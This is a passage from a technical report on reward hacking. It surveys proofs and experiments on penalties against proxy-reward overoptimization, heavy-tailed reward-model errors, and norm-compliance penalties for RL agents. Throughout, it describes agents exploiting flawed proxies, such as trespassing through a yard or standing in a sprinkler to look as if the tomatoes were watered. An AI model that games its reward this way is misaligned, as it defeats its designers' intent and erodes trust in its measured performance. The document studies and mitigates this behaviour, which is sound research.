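Dividing by F_ref makes a given change much more costly where the reference policy seldom goes. If π does something that π_ref never does, χ² is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Otherwise,

(J0(π) − J0(π_ref)) / σ0 ≥ r · (J1(π) − J1(π_ref)) / σ1 − √((1 − r²) χ²).

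The published theorem looks slightly different because Laidlaw and colleagues split the proxy instead of the true reward. They write Z1 as r Z0 plus a remainder and solve for the true improvement, which gives

(J0(π) − J0(π_ref)) / σ0 ≥ (1/r) · [ (J1(π) − J1(π_ref)) / σ1 − √((1 − r²) χ²) ].

Both inequalities are correct. The published one is better for certifying a gain, because its lower bound is positive once the standardized proxy gain exceeds √((1 − r²) χ²), while the first requires a proxy gain 1/r times as large. The first gives a tighter limit on large losses.

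The published bound suggests training the agent to maximize

J1(π) − λ √χ², with λ = σ1 √(1 − r²).

Staying at the reference policy gives a guaranteed change of zero, so an agent that maximizes this objective never ends up with a negative guarantee. But the agent may not improve on the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments where some policy beats the reference under both rewards but the bound can't rise above zero.

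For proxy A, λ is 1.06. The best policy under this objective takes the lawful route 93.7 per cent of the time, crosses the yard the other 6.3 per cent, and never abandons the parcel. The table compares it with two extreme policies.

| Policy | χ² | Actual change in true return | Guaranteed by the published bound | Guaranteed by splitting the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best under the penalty | 0.055 | +0.65 | +0.50 | +0.43 |
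| Always lawful route | 0.11 | +0.90 | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Always yard | 19 | −3.10 | −3.23 | −3.14 |

The penalized agent reaches a true return of 3.75 out of a possible 4. For the agent that always crosses the yard, both bounds are close to the actual loss, so a loss of this size is possible even with a correlation of 0.94.

The guarantee depends on the reference policy used to measure the correlation. The penalized agent never abandons parcels, so under its own behaviour the correlation between the two rewards is −1. If the company made this agent the new reference policy and trained again, still assuming a correlation of 0.94, the objective would lead the agent all the way to the yard.

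### Why a penalty on actions is not enough

RLHF usually penalizes the KL divergence between the new and reference policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states that the new policy visits. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, outside special cases, no penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement in true return. Their theorem covers a broad family of divergences, including KL and chi-squared, and any increasing function of these divergences. For each such penalty and each r below 1, they construct an environment where some policy improves the penalized objective but has a lower true return than the reference policy.

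The construction relies on small changes that accumulate. Suppose an agent starts in a good state and at each step has a 1 per cent chance of moving permanently to a bad state. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, it spends 50 per cent of its discounted time in the good state. If a new policy doubles the chance of leaving to 2 per cent, that share falls to 34 per cent. The average KL divergence between the action probabilities is about 0.001, while the chi-squared divergence between the visit counts is about 0.11. As the horizon grows and the chance of leaving shrinks in proportion, the action divergence tends to zero, but the change in visit counts stays about the same.

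A simulation of insulin dosing for diabetes patients shows the same effect. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy in its actions, but it took patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

The distinction disappears when a language model gives one response to one prompt, because the prompt doesn't depend on the policy. It matters for agents that hold long conversations or use tools, because each action affects what happens next.

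### Experiments with the two kinds of penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. Three are the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators from the earlier experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt. The fourth is a gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The fifth is RLHF, with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy.

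The researchers trained a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour and used it to estimate the ratio of their visit counts. The table gives the median true return over five runs. Returns for traffic and glucose are in thousands, and higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on actions | KL on visit counts | χ² on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
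|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions | not run |

Unpenalized training did worse than the reference policy in every environment, although the proxies were correlated with the true reward under the reference policy. Penalties on visit counts did best in all four environments where the two kinds of penalty differ. In the traffic and glucose tasks, the chi-squared penalty closed about 85 per cent of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward. In the pandemic task it closed only 11 per cent, perhaps because good policies there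 differ greatly from the reference policy.

The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker. In RLHF the difference is 0.13, which is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. A variant of the pandemic experiment that compared only visits to states favoured KL, at −10.24 against −10.68. The table also uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true return, which a designer who can't observe the true reward couldn't identify. Chi-squared and visit-count penalties tended to work over a wider range of strengths, which is a practical advantage when the best strength is unknown.

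### Training against every correlated reward

The penalized objective maximizes a lower bound that isn't always tight. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replace it with the exact worst case over all true rewards that have correlation r with the proxy. Write d for the standardized proxy gain, (J1(π) − J1(π_ref))/σ1. The worst possible true improvement, divided by σ0, is

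r d − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − d²).

The change from the earlier derivation is the −d² under the root. The first term already accounts for the part of the policy's departure that lies in the direction the proxy rewards, so the policy can exploit the unknown remainder only through the rest of its departure.

This has the same form as the worst-case objective of Karwowski and colleagues, which penalizes only movement perpendicular to the proxy. Here r is the cosine of the angle between the rewards, and distances give more weight to actions that the reference policy rarely takes. The published bound of Laidlaw and colleagues becomes positive at the same point as this one, so the two methods certify the same policies as improvements. But they guarantee gains of different sizes, so they select different policies.

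For the three policies in the delivery table, the exact guarantees are +0.65, +0.34 and −3.10. The first and last equal the actual changes because, with three options, the remainder E can point in only two directions, and the true reward lies in the worse one for those two policies. The policy with the best guarantee takes the lawful route 94.4 per cent of the time and the yard 5.6 per cent, for a true return of 3.78, compared with 3.75 under the earlier penalty.

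Liu and colleagues also consider restricting the true reward to a weighted sum of known features, such as journey time and acceleration. This restriction rules out implausible rewards and shows which features a policy is most vulnerable to. In their experiments, the versions with and without this restriction both had higher worst-case returns than the original method and stayed competitive on the true reward. The advantage of the feature-based version shrank when the true reward used features that were absent from training.

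Longer training of the network that estimates visit-count ratios also improved the original method, because it made the agent avoid behaviour the reference policy never showed. Poor estimation therefore caused some of the original method's weakness.

The comparison favours the new method in one respect, since the method was trained to maximize worst-case return, the quantity being compared. The reported worst cases also exclude runs that enter states the reference policy never visits, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. The designer still has to choose r. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose, but they are settings of the algorithm, and the actual correlation may be lower.

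### Repairing the proxy with comparisons

A reference policy can also help to correct the proxy. The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current proxy.
2. Ask people to compare its runs with runs of the reference policy.
3. Learn a correction to add to the original proxy, then return to the first step.

If a comparison shows that the proxy ranks two runs wrongly, the correction could either raise the better run's reward or lower the worse run's. The method favours lowering the worse run's reward, on the assumption that reward hacking usually comes from giving bad behaviour too much reward. It also discourages corrections to runs that the proxy already ranks correctly. Both biases fade over time, so the method can still learn a correction that doesn't fit them.

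For proxy A, the first round compares yard crossings with the reference agent's deliveries. People prefer the lawful route, so the correction lowers the yard's reward below 4. The next policy takes the lawful route, even though the comparisons never showed that the true penalty is 5.

The paper proves that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, its true return is at least that of the reference policy. The proof assumes that people compare every pair of possible runs without error, judging each run by how much its actions lose relative to an optimal policy. Another theorem shows that total regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, but it applies to a version of the method with extra exploration, which the experiments didn't use.

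In four of the same environments, with simulated preferences, the repaired proxies produced policies that beat the reference policy. In every environment, the method matched or outperformed the alternatives, including the penalties of Laidlaw and colleagues applied to the uncorrected proxy. The reference policy could be poor, since it only had to provide a useful contrast. Repair didn't remove the risk of overoptimization, since training on the repaired reward for much longer eventually made performance worse in the glucose task.

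### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

The guarantees above use the variance of the rewards. Guarantees for a KL penalty instead depend on how quickly large errors become rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines the proxy score of an output as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that X exceeds x shrinks more slowly than every exponential function e^(−tx) with t > 0. For example, the error is heavy-tailed if this probability follows a power law such as 1/x³, and light-tailed if the error is normally distributed.

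Their first theorem is about any heavy-tailed quantity with a finite mean:

*For any target M and any ε > 0, some other distribution has a mean above M and a KL divergence of less than ε from the original.*

The construction uses a large threshold t and gives the values above t a total probability of c/t. These values contribute at least c to the mean. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability has grown. With a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence tends to zero as t increases.

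For example, suppose the error under the reference policy exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1, so the average error is 1.5. Under each policy in the table, the error exceeds a threshold t with probability 10/t.

| Threshold t | Probability under reference | Probability under new policy | Average error | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 16.3 | 1.06 | 10⁴ |
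| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 16.5 | 0.020 | 10⁶ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 16.5 | 0.0003 | 10⁸ |

The policy in the last row behaves almost exactly like the reference policy, but its average error is 15 points higher. Raising c can make that average arbitrarily high. If the true reward is light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence can barely change its average, so the proxy return can grow without limit while the true return stays nearly the same. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart and prove that it can occur in language models, where each token extends the text and the reward depends only on the finished text.

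The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them, because they get most of their extra reward from outputs that a model would almost never sample. Kwa and colleagues expect that training with an ordinary KL penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence. They think training is more likely to find such a policy if the designer caps the divergence at a fixed value, because making rare errors more extreme then takes less divergence than producing good outputs.

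Bounding the reward, for instance by clipping extreme values, removes the heavy tail, but it can create a new error when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. A trading agent with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for every loss beyond the clipping threshold, so it would have no incentive to keep those losses smaller.

### Light tails help only if the error is independent

If the error is light-tailed, limiting KL divergence also limits how much the average error can grow. For a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the average grows by at most σ√(2 KL), which has the same form as the ceiling found by Aouad and colleagues. Whether optimization then raises the true reward depends on how the error is related to the true reward.

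Kwa and colleagues state a theorem that if V and X are both light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the true return grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens. The theorem is false as printed because it omits the condition that V and X are independent, which their discussion later supplies. For example, if V is normally distributed and X = −2V, both are light-tailed, but the proxy V + X equals −V, so optimizing it drives the true return down without limit.

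Independence helps because the optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight β reweights each output by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). If V and X are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of V, so the agent improves V exactly as it would by optimizing V directly.

Weaker conditions, such as the error averaging zero at every value of V, don't suffice. In an example from Kwa and colleagues that meets this condition, V is standard normal, and the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. As one selects for ever higher proxy scores, the average true reward tends to 1, because within the noisy range a higher V makes an extreme score more likely. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but their point still holds, since the average true reward stays bounded although much better outputs exist.

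When a policy simply favours outputs with higher proxy scores, independent errors can't cause reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, even if the errors are heavy-tailed. Raising the true reward V never makes a high score less likely, so selecting for high scores can't push the average V below its starting value. But Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of V, the average V among outputs scoring above a threshold t returns to its starting value as t grows. This happens because extreme scores almost always come from extreme errors, although moderately high scores may still indicate good outputs.

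In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study whether the proxy still correlates with the goal among the top-scoring options under the same kind of selection. If the goal and error are both normal, this correlation falls towards zero as selection gets stronger, but extremely slowly. If the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential with a mean of 0.1, the average goal rises from 0.5 to about 0.9 and then levels off. If the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the correlation becomes negative, so more selection makes the result worse.

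They suggest a rough limit on selection when errors have heavy tails. If the overall correlation is ρ, selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. This limit is the top 48 per cent for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14 per cent for 0.99. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

These results assume that the error is independent of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a case where the error depends on the goal. Its mean and variance are the same at every value of the goal, but its tail is heaviest where that value is lowest. Selecting for the highest scores then makes the average value of the goal fall without limit.

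Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine dependence more closely. Suppose the goal and the error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. Among options whose proxy score exceeds a high threshold m, the average goal is approximately

m (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

They conclude that dependence doesn't change the outcome in the light-tailed case, since the goal still grows with m. This conclusion requires their assumption that a is greater than b, which ensures that a + c is positive. The earlier example with X = −2V violates that assumption because a is 1 and b is 4. Since c is −2 in that example, the average goal is about −m.

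Their second example has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is small. The goal is never negative and averages 1 before selection. As the threshold rises, its average after selection falls toward zero, the lowest possible value. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because in this construction a lighter tail makes a large error possible only when the goal is even closer to zero. If the probability of an error above x is 1/x², the average goal at a threshold of 100 is about 0.0001. If the probability is 1/x⁴, it is about 0.00000001. The example shows that the tail alone can't determine the damage, but it doesn't imply that lighter tails are generally worse.

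### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor substitute for text from a real reference policy.

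Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. A policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average score at a KL divergence of 13.35, which is a very poor use of the KL budget. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it doesn't rule out worse exploits. Light-tailed scores also don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, although Kwa and colleagues consider an exception unlikely.

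If errors in reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails can't explain the declining curves Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is dependence, meaning that outputs that exploit a reward model's errors may also have features people dislike. They don't rule out that the reward models used by Gao and colleagues had heavier tails than the open models.

### What the choice of divergence changes

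The two divergences differ greatly for rare outputs. If the reference policy produces an output with probability p and the new policy produces it with a much larger probability q, the KL divergence is roughly q log(q/p), while the chi-squared divergence is roughly q²/p. Making the output 1,000 times rarer under the reference policy adds only about 7q to the KL divergence but multiplies the chi-squared divergence by 1,000.

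If an error has standard deviation σ, its average can rise by at most σ√χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. This holds whatever the shape of the error's tail, as long as its variance is finite. In the power-law example σ is 0.87, so raising the average error by 15 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 300. A sequence of policies can achieve the same increase while its KL divergence tends to zero. Kwa and colleagues point out that measuring KL divergence on visit counts instead of actions wouldn't remove this weakness.

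The chi-squared penalty protects more strongly, but it also penalizes useful changes more heavily. Choosing the best of 1,000 outputs gives a KL divergence of 5.9 and a chi-squared divergence of about 499, even if the proxy is perfect. A designer who sets the chi-squared penalty too high may therefore lose much of the benefit of optimization.

The guarantee also requires an accurate estimate of the error's variance, and this estimate, like a test error, can miss rare outputs. An error of 10,000 on an output with a probability of one in a billion adds only 0.1 to the variance, and a few million samples would almost certainly not include that output.

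## How compliance penalties are built and what is proved about them

Proxies A and B differ from the delivery agent's true reward only in the penalty for crossing the yard. Such penalties are a common way to make a learning agent follow rules. The systematic review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) found that many systems encode ethics in the reward, either as an extra reward alongside goals such as profit or as a penalty for unethical behaviour. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) divides the work into reward specification, which turns ethical knowledge into numbers, and ethical embedding, which combines those numbers with the task reward.

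### From written norms to a penalty

The simplest specification is a list of bad actions, each with a penalty. Such a list is hard to write when the rules have exceptions or use abstract terms. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, derived rewards automatically from abstract norms, such as a buyer's duty to pay, by mapping each term to particular agents, behaviours and objects. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from stated premises. This method, norm-guided reinforcement learning, starts from a normative system with three parts:

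- regulative norms, which state obligations, prohibitions and permissions;
- constitutive norms, which state that one thing counts as another;
- a priority order, which settles conflicts between norms.

In one of Neufeld's examples, a driver must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. The permission works as an exception only if the system also contains the norm that turning right counts as proceeding. The system must also specify what counts as unsafe, for instance moving within a metre of another object.

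The norms are written in defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligation in which exceptions can override default conclusions. To judge an action, the system gives the prover the norms and the facts that are true in the current state. If the prover can derive that the action is forbidden, the agent receives a fixed penalty p, a negative number. Otherwise it receives 0. The designer needs a way to label each state with the relevant facts, but doesn't need a model of the environment's transitions.

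For the delivery agent, the norms could be that crossing a private yard counts as trespassing and that trespassing is forbidden. Adding a permission to cross yards whose owners have agreed would then remove the penalty for those yards without changing the other norms.

### Ethical and ethical-optimal policies

Neufeld keeps the penalty separate from the task reward. The result is a compliance decision process (a "compliance MDP" in the paper), with the same states, actions and transitions as the original task but two rewards. Each policy therefore has a task return, J_T, and a penalty return, J_N. Two definitions, adapted from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, set the standard for good behaviour:

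- A policy is *ethical* if no other policy has a higher penalty return from any state.
- A policy is *ethical-optimal* if it is ethical and has the highest task return, from every state, of all ethical policies.

In the delivery example, let p be −1 for crossing the yard. Always abandoning the parcel, always taking the lawful route, and any mix of the two are all ethical, but only always taking the lawful route is ethical-optimal.

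An ethical policy may still break norms. If every available course of action involves a breach, the ethical policies are those with the smallest discounted total of penalties. Discounting can make this total a poor measure of compliance. With γ = 0.9, one breach now counts as 1, while breaches 10 and 11 steps from now together count as 0.66, so an ethical policy would choose the two later breaches. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) advises against discounting penalties in tasks that always end, so that distant but unavoidable breaches keep their full weight.

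### How large the penalty weight must be

One way to combine the two rewards is a weighted sum, in which the agent maximizes J_T + w J_N for some penalty weight w. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a large enough weight always works:

*In a process with finitely many states and actions, if at least one ethical policy exists, there is a finite weight w for which every optimal policy under the weighted sum is ethical-optimal.*

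The proof compares an ethical-optimal policy π* with each unethical deterministic policy ρ. From some state, ρ has a lower penalty return than π*. It can be optimal there only if its task return makes up for the difference, which is impossible once

w > (J_T(ρ) − J_T(π*)) / (J_N(π*) − J_N(ρ)).

There are finitely many deterministic policies, so some finite weight exceeds all of these ratios and rules out every unethical policy. The remaining policies all have the same penalty return, so the weighted sum ranks them by task return. The best are therefore ethical-optimal.

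In the delivery example, crossing the yard raises task reward by 5 − 4 = 1 and incurs one unit of penalty, so any penalty weight above 1 makes crossing a net loss.

The existence condition can fail for Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues because they use two ethical rewards, a penalty for breaking norms and a bonus for praiseworthy acts, and require ethical policies to maximize both. If the only way to do something praiseworthy is to break a norm, no policy maximizes both, and the theorem doesn't apply. With Neufeld's single penalty, the condition always holds in a finite process with discounting, since some policy maximizes the penalty return from every state.

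Their worked example is a game in which an agent finds rubbish blocking its way. It can throw the rubbish at another agent, push it aside harmlessly or take it to a bin. Three policies are optimal for some weight:

| Policy | Task return | Penalty | Bonus | Weights at which it is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | 0 to 0.24 |
| Avoid hitting the other agent | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
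| Take the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

An agent trained with the weight set to 0.71 took the rubbish to the bin. It was trained by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues find the weight by computing all the policies that are optimal for some weight and then solving a set of linear inequalities. This takes more computation than solving the task itself. In 2023, Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez proposed a similar embedding for systems of several learning agents.

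A finite weight can still be very large. Suppose an agent gains a reward of 1 now from a move that makes a breach unavoidable 50 steps later. With γ = 0.9, that breach adds about 0.005 to the discounted penalty, so the weight must exceed 194 to deter the move.

The required weight also depends on the environment. If the lawful route is closed, the delivery agent can only abandon the parcel, for a reward of −10, or cross the yard, for a reward of 5, so deterring the crossing takes a weight above 15. Abandoning the parcel is then the ethical-optimal policy, but the designers' own penalty for crossing is 5, so they would prefer the agent to cross. An ethical-optimal policy gives the norm absolute priority, so it can be the wrong target when the true reward puts a finite penalty on violating the norm.

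### Putting the penalty first

The second method needs no weight because it ranks actions lexicographically. The agent learns two values for each action, one for future penalties and one for future task reward. In each state, it keeps only the actions with the best penalty value and picks the one among them with the best task value. Neufeld proves that the resulting policy is ethical-optimal if an ethical policy exists.

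The proof sketch leaves out the condition that task values must be calculated on the assumption that the agent will also act ethically later. Suppose one lawful road leads to the customer and another leads only to the gate of a private yard. If the task values are calculated as though the agent may cross the yard later, the road to the gate can have the higher value. Once at the gate, the agent has to turn back because it ranks avoiding the penalty above the task. Its policy is ethical, but its task return is lower than it could have been.

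Neufeld also proves that the size of the raw penalty p does not affect which policies are ethical, because changing p only rescales the penalty returns. Neufeld therefore concludes that the value of p is irrelevant and sets it to −1. This is right for the lexicographic method, but in a weighted sum the agent's choice depends on the product of w and the size of p. A weight of 1.5 deters the yard crossing when p is −1, but not when p is −0.5, because the effective penalty is then 0.75.

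The weight theorem and the result about p apply to the norms as written. Neither limits the harm if the designers state a norm wrongly or if the logic mishandles one, as it can with obligations that arise only after a breach.

### From the optimum to a trained agent

The guarantees also concern exact optima. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) adds the qualification that the agent must first learn a policy close enough to the optimum. A short calculation shows how close that is for the weighted sum. Let w₀ be the smallest weight at which the ethical-optimal policy is optimal, possibly in a tie. If w is greater than w₀ and a trained policy's weighted return is within ε of the maximum, its penalty return falls short of the best possible by at most

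ε / (w − w₀).

Proxy B has a weight of 3 and w₀ is 1, so an agent within 0.2 of the highest return under proxy B crosses the yard at most 10 per cent of the time. A larger weight tightens the limit for a given ε, but it may make training harder and so increase ε.

Neufeld tested the method on a small version of Pac-Man, a game in which the player collects food in a maze while avoiding ghosts. After eating a special pellet, Pac-Man can eat the ghost for 200 extra points. The rules of the normative system are that Pac-Man must be benevolent, that eating a person is not benevolent, and that eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person. The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games. Some runs added a supervisor, which uses the same prover to filter out forbidden actions during play. The weighted sum and the lexicographic method produced identical results, so the table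 combines them.

| Training | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Task reward and penalty | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Task reward only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Task reward and penalty | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The penalty removed about five-sixths of the breaches while barely lowering the score. Adding the supervisor removed nearly all of the rest, so those breaches were avoidable. The trained policy was therefore not ethical in the sense of the definition, although an optimal policy is guaranteed to be. Too small a penalty weight is unlikely to be the reason, because agents trained with the lexicographic method, which has no weight, ate just as many ghosts. More probably, the agents' estimates of future penalties were still inaccurate in some states.

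The supervisor alone prevented every breach, but it badly disrupted an agent that had learned to rely on forbidden moves. Neufeld compares this to a vehicle that has to turn back because it detects that a road is private only when it gets there. An agent trained with the penalty can choose a lawful route from the start.

In a larger maze with two ghosts, a table of values for every state was too big, so the agents estimated values from a few features of the state. Combining the penalty with the task reward in a weighted sum cut ghosts eaten per game from 1.67 to 0.034. With the supervisor alone, the figure was 0.043, partly because the supervisor couldn't stop Pac-Man from getting trapped between two edible ghosts. With both the penalty and the supervisor, it was 0.021. The lexicographic agent stayed at its starting position, where it could not break any norm. Under a strict priority, even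 a tiny difference in estimated penalties outweighs any amount of task reward.

The choice of features also mattered. When Neufeld added a permission to eat blue ghosts, the agent still avoided them, because its features counted nearby ghosts without distinguishing their colours. Separate features for blue and orange ghosts fixed this, after which the agent ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game. The theorem assumes that the agent can represent every policy, but an agent that can't tell the two colours apart can't do this.

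### Norms from several stakeholders

Alcaraz extends Neufeld's approach to norms that several parties may dispute. A model of each stakeholder, such as a taxi company or the police, supplies arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. For example, taxis are exempt from the norm against stopping on the road unless there is a parking space nearby. A judging program works out which arguments to accept and returns −1 for each norm the agent has violated. The agent then chooses its actions lexicographically, as in Neufeld's second method.

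In one illustration, a taxi has four options near a waiting customer:

| Action | Expected task reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The lexicographic agent drives at 50 km/h. A weighted-sum agent would do the same only with a weight above 40. Alcaraz advises against weighted sums because, if rewards have no upper limit, some reward may always be large enough to justify a violation. This reasoning is consistent with Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' theorem, since returns in a finite process with discounting are always bounded.

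Alcaraz also proposes a tolerance margin, which keeps any action whose expected violations are within a set distance of the minimum. This prevents small estimation errors from determining which action the agent picks, which might help an agent like the motionless Pac-Man. But the agent applies the margin at every decision, so the tolerated risks can add up. Alcaraz reports that in the simplest of several simulated taxi tasks, agents with and without the margin quickly learned to avoid violations and came close to the best possible reward. The thesis leaves formal guarantees for future work.

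### When penalties mostly stop the agent

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less favourable result. Its environments are simulated public places, such as a café, where a newcomer must reach two goals in turn without breaking a hidden and arbitrary norm. For example, one norm allows movement only on even-numbered turns, and another reserves particular doors for particular groups. The researchers trained a separate neural network for each of 50 norms, over a million steps each. The reward was 10 for each goal, with penalties of 0.1 for each step, 5 for a collision and 20 for a violation. They then repeated the training without the collision and violation penalties.

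Joint success in the table means reaching both goals without a violation. Each row covers 150 test episodes in the café where the networks had trained. The simple network processes all its inputs as one list, while the convolutional network first detects local patterns in the map.

| Network | Penalties | Task success | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | No | 100.0% | 6.7% |
| Simple | Yes | 10.7% | 8.0% |
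| Convolutional | No | 98.3% | 8.7% |
| Convolutional | Yes | 16.0% | 12.7% |

The penalties almost eliminated the simple network's task success and increased its jointly successful episodes only from 10 to 12. Both penalized networks waited on about 55 per cent of steps overall, and on every step in about a fifth of episodes.

Under this reward, waiting earned less than reaching both goals without a violation, which a planner that knew the norms did in every test. Before discounting, doing this in 50 steps earns 15, while waiting through a 200-step training episode earns −20. So the agent probably failed to learn the better policy, perhaps because its early random moves led to many penalties of 20 before it had found the goals. An extra reward for moving closer to the goal raised the simple network's task success to 39.0 per cent, but its joint success only to 8.7 per cent.

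Some norms also fall outside the theorem's assumptions because the networks' input lacks information the norms depend on. One norm forbids moving on four consecutive turns, but the input records only the agent's previous move, so the same input can precede a permitted move or a forbidden one.

The experiment also can't separate the effects of the collision and violation penalties, because Li and colleagues removed them together, and they trained each network only once per norm. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no penalty training on these norms, had a joint success rate of 44.0 per cent when it had to infer the norm and 90.7 per cent when the researchers told it the norm.

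## What a misstated norm can cost

An agent that perfectly obeys its written norms can still do harm if its designers misstated them. A misstated norm can leave harmful acts unpunished or penalize acts that the designers wanted.

### A bound from missed breaches and false alarms

Suppose the true reward is the task reward minus w for each act that breaks the intended norm, and the proxy is the task reward minus w for each act that a test flags. A missed breach is an act that breaks the intended norm but the test doesn't flag. A false alarm is an act that the test flags even though it doesn't break the intended norm.

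With returns and visit counts again multiplied by 1 − γ, let MB(π) and FA(π) be the shares of missed breaches and false alarms in the visit counts of policy π. The task rewards cancel, so a policy's two returns differ only through the test's errors:

J1(π) − J0(π) = w [MB(π) − FA(π)].

Let π* be the intended policy, which is best under the true reward, and π̂ the trained policy, which is best under the proxy. Then

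J0(π*) ≤ J1(π*) + w FA(π*)

J1(π*) ≤ J1(π̂)

J1(π̂) ≤ J0(π̂) + w MB(π̂).

The regret J0(π*) − J0(π̂) is therefore at most

w [MB(π̂) + FA(π*)].

This bound is original to this report, but its derivation uses only the linearity of returns. If training stops ε short of the highest proxy return, the bound grows by ε.

Only two kinds of error can add to the regret, namely breaches by the trained agent that the test misses and false alarms on the behaviour the designers wanted. Suppose the delivery agent's test also wrongly flags a slow public road with a task reward of 2. With w = 5, this road scores higher than the yard under the true reward but lower under the proxy, so the two rewards are hackable. The regret is still zero, because neither the trained nor the intended policy uses the road.

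Designers can estimate false alarms before training by running the test on examples of good behaviour. Missed breaches are harder to estimate in advance because they depend on what the trained agent will do.

Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for constrained Markov decision processes, in which an agent maximizes its task return while keeping the expected total of some cost within a limit. They infer the cost from an expert's behaviour. For any policy, the true and inferred totals differ by at most the discounted sum of the errors in the inferred cost at the states and actions the policy visits. If the cost is 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise, that sum is [MB(π) + FA(π)]/(1 − γ).

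Yue and colleagues also give a simpler version, in which the difference is at most the largest error at any step divided by 1 − γ, but it is useless for a yes-or-no test because a single mistake makes the largest error 1. Both versions limit the error in a policy's measured cost, while the bound above limits the true return lost by training on the wrong test.

### Omitted norms and false prohibitions

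Proxy A omits the norm against crossing the yard, so every crossing is a missed breach. The trained agent always crosses, and the bound is w. Crossing also raises the task reward by 1, so the actual regret is w − 1 for any w above 1. This regret grows with w, even though the agent behaves the same way however much the designers care about trespassing.

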